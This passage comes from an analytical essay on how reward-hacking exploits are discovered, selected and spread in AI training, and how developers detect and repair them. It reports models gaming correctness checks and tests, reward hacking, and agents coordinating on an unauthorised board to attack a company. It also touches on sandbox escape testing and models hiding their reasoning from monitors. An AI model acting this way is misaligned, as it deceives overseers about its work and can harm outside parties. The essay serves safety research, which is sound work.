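Suppose a set of tasks has 70 flaws, whose chances of being found in a single run are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in 10 to one in 100 million. There are then ten flaws for each factor of ten.

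| Number of runs | Expected exploits found | Chance of finding a given one-in-a-million flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 22 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 32 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 42 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 52 | 63% |

If the 70 flaws are independent of each other, ten runs have about a 98% chance of finding at least one, so it is safe to predict here that some exploit will turn up. But ten thousand runs would still have a 99% chance of missing a given one-in-a-million flaw.

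From 1,000 runs upwards, each tenfold increase in the number of runs uncovers about ten more flaws. A search of 1,000 runs mostly finds flaws with a per-run chance above about one in a thousand and mostly misses rarer ones. With 10,000 runs, that threshold falls to about one in ten thousand, and ten flaws lie between the two thresholds. Each new find therefore takes more runs than the last. After 1,000 runs, it takes about 260 more to raise the expected number of finds by one, and after 10,000 it takes about 2,600 more.

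This pattern depends on how the chance of being found varies among the flaws. If all 70 had a one-in-a-million chance of being found in each run, 1,000 runs would find 0.07 of them on average and 10,000 runs would find 0.7. The number found would then grow in proportion to search until few flaws were left.

### What software testers found

The best data on real flaws come from fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs in the hope that one will crash it and expose a bug. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They ran the fuzzer LibFuzzer 20 times, for six hours each time, on each of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could use).

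In eight minutes of fuzzing, 32 machines exposed roughly four more vulnerabilities than one machine did, or a little under one more each time the number of machines doubled. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97% of the variation in vulnerabilities found. The gain per doubling was roughly constant, as in the example with 70 flaws.

Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines in these experiments by dividing every time in the record of an ordinary fuzzing campaign by 32, as if one machine had worked 32 times faster. They therefore measured how the number of finds grows when the same search runs for longer. They also report that 512 machines would expose the same vulnerabilities in under a minute instead of 5 hours and 40 minutes, but this follows directly from dividing the times by 512.

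Some bugs were much easier to find than others. LibFuzzer found the bug in the c-ares library within 20 seconds in all 20 runs, but it never found those in two other programs. To explain the overall pattern, Böhme and Falk simulated bugs whose chances of being found were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The chance of finding a single bug rose along an S-shaped curve, but the curves for a thousand bugs added up to nearly a straight line. Such a spread is therefore enough to produce the pattern, though other spreads might do so too.

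The pattern also had exceptions. A second fuzzer, AFL, did worse than the law predicts on three of the six programs tested. In the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than eight. In an XML library, code coverage suddenly jumped, so the researchers extended that test to three months and saw two separate phases of logarithmic growth. A search can evidently get past an obstacle after which new finds are easy again, much as only stronger agents reached the score overflow in Montezuma's Revenge.

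Böhme and Falk illustrate their law with a thought experiment. Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines have stopped finding bugs, and a hundred times as many machines then find five critical ones in a month. After Google fixes these, an attacker with a hundred times more machines than that would find at most another five. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with only twice as many machines as Google finds a bug at 15% or less, but this looks like a mistake. A doubling is about 15% of a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it should add 15% of five bugs, or 0.75 on average, and the chance of finding at least one is then about 50%.

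### How a learner differs from a fuzzer

The two fuzzers save inputs that reach new code, so their search keeps moving into unexplored parts of the program. A reinforcement-learning run instead reinforces whatever earns reward, which can lead it to an exploit quickly or keep it repeating behavior that never comes near one. Once a run has learned one exploit, it may also spend most of its attempts on that one and find few others.

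A fuzzer needs only one crash to expose a bug, while a learner may need hundreds of rewards to learn an exploit, as in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues. If most of the remaining flaws yield far fewer rewards than that in a run, extra seeds will add very few finds, and the fuzzing law would overestimate how many exploits more runs will find.

But the law could still hold for *longer* runs. If the number of rewards needed to learn an exploit stays the same, a model trained for ten times as long can learn exploits that it tries a tenth as often. If propensities are also spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in length lets the model learn the same number of new exploits. This assumes that the model doesn't drop the rare behaviour during training, and nobody has tested it.

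Böhme and Falk also did some preliminary tests with fuzzers that actually ran in parallel. A group of 32 covered far more code when they shared the useful inputs they found. Without sharing, they did little better than 32 testers generating inputs purely at random. Separate training runs don't pool their rewards, so they are more like the fuzzers that didn't share.

### Do language models show the same spread?

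*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data on language models given many attempts at each task. The tasks were 128 maths problems and 159 harmful requests that attackers had tried to get past several models' refusals. For any single task, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. But the average failure rate across all tasks fell much more slowly.

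The reason is that some problems had extremely low chances of success per attempt. If the number of problems with chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is near zero, the share still unsolved after k attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−b). With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the number of unsolved problems. A smaller b means that more of the problems are very hard. In the example with 70 flaws, the chances are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is the limiting case where b is zero.

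Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers got it to answer every harmful request within their budget of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed them down. A search can find every flaw quickly if none of them is very rare.

These results come from finished models attempting maths problems, rather than from models finding exploits during training. They still make it plausible that the chances of different exploits also differ by many factors of ten, as they seem to in software.

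### Forecasting one particular behaviour

The sum over flaws doesn't help a developer worried about one specific behaviour. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues addresses this case by extrapolating from the riskiest test queries.

The method converts each query's probability p of producing the behaviour into a score, −log(−log p), which rises by the same amount whenever the number of zeros in the odds halves. It assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. It fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to higher scores.

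Suppose one query in 100 has at least a one-in-100-million chance of producing the behaviour, and one query in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Searching ten times as many queries has halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. Extending the line halves it again with each further tenfold increase, which gives a chance of one in 100 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 10 for the worst of 100,000. Trying each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour.

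The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value tends towards one of three standard forms. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, implies a straight line. Jones and colleagues justify choosing it with a loose analogy to how language models improve with more training, so the main support for the choice is that it fits the data.

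The forecasts are useful but rough. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of up to 90,000, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The 86% mentioned earlier is for one combination of these sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been far larger than tenfold. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

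The method assumes the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt their queries and users find new uses for a model. They tested deployments only up to a thousand times larger than the test set, although real deployments can be millions of times larger.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a case where the method consistently fails. They used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They say this can happen because the tail does not follow a straight line, or because the test set lacks a rare kind of input that produces the worst results. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test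 with a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. Better curve fitting does not solve this problem if common inputs carry little information about the rare ones.

Angell and colleagues report more success with a related method. They used 30% of 7,725 queries to reliably estimate the risk from the other 70%. This was a much easier test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and all the queries were rewordings of 309 originals.

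A developer could apply the same approach to exploits by replacing user queries with training tasks and measuring how likely the model is to use a given exploit on each one. Rare tasks would then cause the same problem as rare inputs. For example, a forecast for o3 based only on the RE-Bench tasks where METR found no exploits would have missed the task where METR found one in every run. As with exposure, the developer would also have to name the exploit in advance.

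### Do stronger models find more?

So far we have assumed that the chance of finding each flaw in a single run stays fixed as search grows. Several security researchers objected to this assumption in Böhme and Falk's law, because a better fuzzer can make a bug easier to find by several factors of ten. A better model can do the same. In the example with 70 flaws, making every flaw ten times easier to find has about the same effect as doing ten times as many runs.

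Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported something like this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They wrote that agents had discovered more complex and harder-to-detect exploits as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning. They called this "anecdotally true" and gave no figures, but their examples suggest that skill matters. One agent found compiled files that contained the reference solution and decompiled them. Another wrote its own version of a whole software library to replace the functions that checked its work. A much weaker model might have almost no chance of doing either.

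The agent found simple exploits in the same training run. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and another caused the tests to be skipped. Each spread to nearly every task before OpenAI's staff fixed the flaw.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two DeepSeek models to estimate the effect of reinforcement learning. Both have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from worked examples, used exploits in 0.4% to 0.8% of cases. R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, used them in 12% to 16% of cases on the same tasks, at least 15 times as often. Comparisons between models from other companies also suggest that reinforcement learning increases exploit use. But all of the later training differed between the two DeepSeek models, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

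Other results from 2026 point in the opposite direction:

- *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much worse a model's code does on hidden tests than on the tests it can see. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest still had one. However, a weak model that honestly writes fragile code would also have a large gap.
- In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models exploited their reward less. The largest, with 32 billion weights, still had an exploit rate of 11.9% with the better of two reward designs.

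Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in 21 text games and tested twelve models. Average exploitation rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and models that were better at winning honestly were not clearly more or less likely to exploit. In a separate experiment, most of the models tested exploited more when the games were harder. This could help reconcile the conflicting results, because a stronger model can more easily complete a given task without an exploit, but its developers then move on to harder tasks.

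All these figures measure how often models used exploits, not how many different exploits they found. A model can have a very high exploit rate after only one discovery. In one of Roth and colleagues' tests, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find a hidden file with the answer, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. R1-Zero's higher rate might therefore mean that it finds many more exploits, or just that it uses the same few more often.

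### Whether the easy flaws run out

Suppose developers repair every flaw they find and do 1,000 runs a year on the set of 70 flaws. They find about 22 exploits in the first year, three in the second and about half of one in the tenth. To keep finding exploits at a steady rate, they have to keep multiplying the total search, either by doing more runs or by using models that find each flaw more easily. If more runs and better models together doubled the total search every year, developers would find about three new exploits a year until few were left. The evidence on stronger models is too mixed to say whether their ability to find flaws is improving that fast.

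The easy flaws might also never run out, because developers keep adding new tasks. If they replaced the whole set of tasks each year with a similar one, 1,000 runs on each set would find about 22 new exploits a year, even if the models didn't improve. Fewer than one in fifty of those exploits would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of being found in a given run. Finding new exploits at a steady rate is therefore weak evidence that the search is reaching the rare ones.

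## What happens after one run succeeds

So far, an exploit has counted as found once a single run finds it. But if the exploit stays in that run and nobody uses the resulting model, the discovery has no further effect. An exploit can reach other models through copied weights, saved programs, training data or messages between running copies. It can also spread no further if the developer notices a strange score, discards the model and repairs the flaw.

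### Copying the best performers during training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, described a method that DeepMind used for game-playing agents and other networks. Instead of training many networks separately and picking the best one at the end, the method copies good networks over bad ones along the way. One version works like this:

1. Start between 10 and 80 networks with different random weights and different settings, such as the learning rate.
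2. Train each network on its own for one to ten million steps of play.
3. Score each network by its average reward over its last ten games.
4. If a network ranks in the bottom fifth, overwrite its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top fifth.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, then return to step 2.

On a set of 3D maze and navigation games, a population of 40 networks reached 106% of human performance, while 40 separate runs with random settings reached 93%. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute part of the gain to networks sharing the benefits of luck, because agents that explored successfully were "quickly propagated to more workers".

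An exploit would spread in the same way. Suppose one of 40 networks learns an exploit that always puts it in the top eight. Each of the bottom eight then copies a random member of the top eight, so on average one of them picks up the exploit. The number of networks with the exploit roughly doubles each round until they fill the top eight, and after that eight more get it every round. If the method ranks all the networks at the same time, the whole population has the exploit after about eight rounds on average. Any of the 40 networks can therefore make the discovery for the whole population.

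Even an unreliable trick can raise a network's average score. A network that reached Q\*bert's blinking platforms in 8 of 30 games would reach them at least once in ten games about 96% of the time. One such game would lift its ten-game average to around 100,000 points, far above what networks without the trick scored.

Copying can also prevent a discovery, because it overwrites the weights of any network in the bottom fifth, including any half-learned exploit that has not yet raised the network's score. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer often did worse, because they could settle on one early solution and stop exploring.

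### Keeping the fastest program

A search can also spread an exploit without changing any weights. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the start-up Sakana AI that speeds up kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor. The system prompts several language models for new versions of a kernel, runs them, rejects those whose output differs from the original's, and times the rest. It then puts up to five of the accepted versions into the next prompt, ordered from slowest to fastest, so that the models can improve on them. Successful kernels also go into an archive that supplies examples for related tasks. A kernel that wrongly passes the correctness check can therefore become an example for later attempts.

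Sakana AI reported that its kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on 186 of 250 tasks, and at least 50 times as fast for some operations. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the team had already thrown out some early results because the system had cheated by reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

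Sakana AI missed another exploit in the kernels it published. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of them and found that they used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Within four days of the paper's date, Sakana AI had confirmed this and apologised. It added that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

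*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports later tests of a revised system, which achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks. Leaving out the tasks with known loopholes lowered the average to 1.49 times, removing about three quarters of the apparent gain. Some of the fake speedups were between 50 and 120 times.

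*EvoEngineer* (2025) retested the kernels that Sakana AI had released. The number that at least matched PyTorch fell from 63 to 22 on what appears to be the benchmark's easiest level, and the median speedup fell from 1.13 to 0.82, which is slower than PyTorch. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Sakana AI had not published its original test scripts. After the flaw was repaired, a new run of the same kind of search achieved a median speedup of 1.10. The method could find real improvements, but the faulty check had also let through many false ones.

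The fake kernels remained available after the correction. Sakana AI's original release included more than 17,000 kernels described as verified, which it recommended for fine-tuning other models. Over a year later, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) still had to screen the kernels before using them as a comparison. For each of 59 problems, its team took the fastest kernel marked as correct, rejected it if it gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, and moved on to the next fastest. Fine-tuning a model on the archive without such a filter could teach it the exploits.

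Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which also has language models rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score well, had similar trouble with mathematical problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited weak verifiers, such as those that relied on answers from cheap language models or checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must stay positive between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks 1,000 points. A function that dips below zero between two points passes, and if the dip improves its score, the search will keep it and build on it.

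### Training on another model's answers

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by a stronger one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this fine-tuning can pass on exploits that nobody meant to include.

Their task is an arithmetic puzzle. The model might get the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and have to reach 57, using each number exactly once. It also gets two short files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and returns both. The model earns its reward if the test passes, which it can achieve by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or rewriting the test. A hidden check compares the answer with the original puzzle, so the researchers can count exploits exactly. The model never receives the result.

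Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, using GRPO alone. Only two learned to exploit, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

The team then collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it occasionally changed the test to accept any answer. The team kept only the answers that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. This removed a few hundred failures but none of the successful exploits. Fewer than 200 of the remaining 15,599 answers, about 1.2%, were exploits.

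After fine-tuning on this data, the models still almost never used exploits. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, most of the larger models had begun to learn them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to exploit before, used exploits on 96.3% of test puzzles by the end of training when it always chose the most likely next word, and on 85% when it sampled words at random. Of the four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, only Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B stayed below 20%.

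Applied here, the exposure calculation from Lyu and colleagues' experiments suggests why such a small share might be enough. Each training step used 32 puzzles with eight answers each, or 256 answers. If a fine-tuned model produced exploits as often as its data did, about three answers per step would earn reward through an exploit. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no exploit became established below 1.92 such answers per step. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, and the Llama 3.1 8B result shows that exposure to the same data doesn't determine the outcome.

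In another test, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 answers and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. Three small models exploited earlier when the share was higher. Even at 5%, or 100 exploits, Llama 3.2 3B eventually exploited about 80% of the time. The same model had exploited less than 20% of the time with the larger set, which contained nearly twice as many exploits. The share of exploits in the data therefore seems to matter more than their number, at least for small models.

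The 7-billion-weight model also seems to have learned a particular method from the data. It nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. A 3-billion-weight model that had learned to exploit by reinforcement learning alone never rewrote the test and changed the puzzle instead. In one case it couldn't reach the target of 57, so it wrote an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

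Training on the puzzles also increased cheating on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of passing solutions that used an exploit rose from 3% to 38%. These solutions typically hard-coded the visible tests' expected answers, a different method from the one learned on the puzzles.

These results matter for the many-runs argument because one success can change other runs' chances of finding the exploit. A model that starts from copied weights already has the exploit. Training on the successful model's answers makes other models more prone to use it, which can raise their chance of finding it in each run from nearly zero to nearly one. A stronger model that finds an exploit once in a hundred attempts can therefore make it easy to learn for every model trained on its answers, and those models' runs are no longer independent tries.

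### Messages between running copies

An exploit can also spread among running copies of a model if they can write to each other. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cyber-security evaluation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

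Communication of this kind hardly affects the chance that any agent finds an exploit, but it can greatly increase how many agents use it. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular exploit. At least one finds it about 70% of the time. When that happens, typically one or two agents use it if they are isolated, but hundreds can if they share a message board.

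We can't tell from the number of participants how many would have found a similar route on their own. The knowledge disappears when the agents stop, unless somebody saves the messages where later agents can read them or trains a model on the transcripts. Agents that exchange tens of thousands of messages also leave investigators far more evidence than one agent working alone.

### High scores can give exploits away

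The opposing argument is that selection and detection both depend on the score. A developer would select a run that scores sixteen times as much as the next best, but would also investigate it. The Freiburg team found the blinking platforms by watching the games.

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, describes a similar case in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Its model scored suspiciously well on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, and an employee joked that reinforcement learning would soon bring the score to 100%. The task files turned out to include each project's version history, where the agent could look up the reference solution. Poolside fixed this easily.

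Developers can also make exploits less likely to spread by selecting models by a measure that the exploit doesn't affect. Jaderberg and colleagues did something similar with image generators. They copied the networks that did best on one quality score and judged the results by a related one, because they feared that selecting by the second score directly would fit the networks to its quirks. In *Countdown-Code*, honest performance stopped improving or fell when the models began to exploit. Selecting models by the hidden arithmetic check would have favoured those that still solved the puzzles.

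Cleaning the training data worked even better. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from o4-mini's answers before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never used exploits during the same reinforcement learning. It solved about 78% of the puzzles without them, the best result of any condition. The cleaning required an exact check of every answer, but only once, before training.

If the exploits are already in the model, developers can still penalise them. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for an exploit by 25%, 50% or 75%, and each penalty kept exploits below 20% while honest performance continued to improve. In this setup, a program can detect every exploit by comparing the files before and after, because a model that passes the test without solving the puzzle must have changed a file. Telling the model not to touch the test also suppressed exploits, but the stricter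 wording reduced honest performance to zero.

Deng and colleagues would avoid some of the problem by choosing recipes that delay exploitation, so that training can end before it takes over.

### When repairs fall behind

Detection helps only if someone acts on it. Deng and colleagues note that exploits in coding tasks are often easy to detect but difficult to prevent, and they cite an account by a leading developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both a successful repair and a system that could not keep up.

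In February 2026, during a reinforcement learning run, a model called Mythos Preview began to leave notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward that Anthropic had meant for honesty. Anthropic repaired both habits before release by going back to a version from three days earlier, changing the tasks and continuing training from there.

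By that spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks so quickly that exploits and configuration errors began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them. An automated system reviewed every task environment (the task together with its software and grader), but a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. Some of these were broken but contained no exploits.

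Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about environments as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Other flaws never triggered a warning, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many. In an earlier case, Anthropic did not notice Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to use exploits until late in training.

In a later assessment of its 2026 security incidents, Anthropic wrote that pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, and that reducing exploits becomes harder as models advance. The company is assessing itself, but these are admissions of failure, so they are more credible than a claim that the repairs were working.

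A repair may also achieve less than it seems to. After fixing the version history, Poolside's staff checked more samples and found several more layers of exploits, the deepest of which they could not remove by patching the benchmark. Lyu and colleagues saw the same on a small scale when they blocked a winning pattern.

### Searching for flaws before training

Developers can also run the parallel search first to find flaws. Anthropic now advises organisations that test its models to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, the closed-off computer system where the test takes place. The model studies the configuration, then tries to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. Because evaluations can involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends doing this search at length before the first run.

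A search of this kind has two advantages over an ordinary training run. First, the testers can ask for exploits, which made a large difference for Qwen 3 32B in EleutherAI's experiment. Second, a tester needs to see an exploit only once, while a model may need hundreds of rewards to learn it. A checker that read every answer could therefore catch exploits that are too rare for a model to learn during training.

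The tester must still recognise the exploit, and finding unknown flaws requires some independent check of the answers. If a developer had a perfect check, the developer could use it as the grader. An expensive check can still be useful, because the developer may be able to afford it for a few thousand answers before training but not for the many millions during training.

### A model of survival

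We can combine discovery, detection and selection in one formula. Let N be the number of runs and p the chance that a run finds and learns the exploit. Let d be the chance that the developer catches a successful run and discards it, and s the chance that an uncaught one is selected for release, copying or use as a source of training data. Each run then has a probability of p(1 − d)s of producing an exploit that survives. If the runs are independent and this probability is small, the chance that at least one exploit survives is:

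1 − exp(−Np(1 − d)s)

With 3,000 runs and p = 0.001, we expect three runs to find the exploit. Suppose half of the uncaught ones are selected, so s = 0.5. If developers catch half of the runs that find the exploit, the expected number of survivors is 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the chance of at least one survivor is 53%. If they catch nine in ten, that chance falls to 14%.

In this model, catching nine finds in ten has the same effect as doing a tenth as many runs. Ten times as many runs would cancel the benefit. But the formula assumes that developers discard the model and leave the flaw in place. If the first catch leads to an immediate repair for everybody, the exploit survives only if a successful run escapes detection and is selected before any other is caught. With the same values of p and s, the two assumptions give very different results:

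| Finds caught | 3,000 runs, discard only | 3,000 runs, repair after first catch | 30,000 runs, discard only | 30,000 runs, repair after first catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 30% | 99.9% | 33% |
| 90% | 14% | 5% | 78% | 5% |
| 99% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 14% | 0.5% |

If developers fix the flaw once they catch a run exploiting it, then beyond a certain number of runs, adding more barely raises the risk of a lasting exploit. More runs make it more likely that an exploit escapes detection early, but also that developers catch one early. This is the strongest objection to the claim that enough runs make a lasting exploit nearly certain.

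A repair helps only the runs it reaches. Suppose the 30,000 runs belong to ten laboratories that share a flaw but not their repairs. If each laboratory catches the exploit nine out of ten times a run finds it, each has a 5% chance of letting the exploit survive, and the chance that at least one does is 40%. Sakana AI's benchmark was public, so outsiders could report its flaws to everyone, but most commercial training tasks are private. Repairs also take time, and runs already under way may find the exploit before the repair reaches them.

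We have little evidence about d. METR's comparison of two detection methods allows a very rough estimate. The first method caught two thirds of the exploits that the second found, and the second caught half of those that the first found. If the methods miss exploits independently, together they would catch about 83%, and the chance of survival would be 22% for 3,000 runs without repair. But this estimate is based on only five exploits, and both methods could miss the same subtle ones.

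### Which exploits developers are likely to catch

Detection depends heavily on the exploit, but the formula treats it as a matter of luck. If a monitor always misses a certain kind of exploit, thirty exploits of that kind are no more likely to trigger it than one. An average catch rate of 90% could mean that developers always catch nine kinds of exploit and never the tenth. More runs would then make it nearly certain that an exploit of the tenth kind survives.

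Exploits that produce absurd results are the easiest to catch. A kernel that runs 100 times faster than a well-tested library looks suspicious, as does a score of a million in a game where good agents reach 24,000. Exploits that leave a clear trace, such as an edited test file, are also easy to catch if somebody has recorded the change.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the non-profit research group MIRI, cites Thaman's finding that models explicitly justified the exploit in their written reasoning in 72% of exploit episodes. A monitor that relies on these justifications could catch at most that share, and probably less, because the models often presented the exploit as a legitimate solution. Training a model against such a monitor can also teach it to hide its reasoning, as Baker and colleagues warned.

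Exploits that resemble honest mistakes are much harder to catch. On the programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues had to tell apart solutions that copied the expected answers and general solutions that had a bug. Both kinds pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. One model wrote a function that always returned 1 and added a comment that this was to make the test pass. Another wrote code that sorted a list correctly but didn't handle a special case. The team used a language model to separate the two kinds, and its labels matched people's in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the set of problems.

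Exploits with small gains are the most likely to be selected without causing alarm. Suppose a developer trains ten models whose scores vary with a spread of 0.05, which *What Broke & Why* gives as typical for seeds. One of them has learned an exploit that adds 0.05 to its score. A lucky seed could gain as much, so the score gives no reason to investigate. Yet the model has about a 34% chance of coming first, compared with 10% without the exploit. A model whose exploit added a million points would come first every time, but somebody would probably investigate it.
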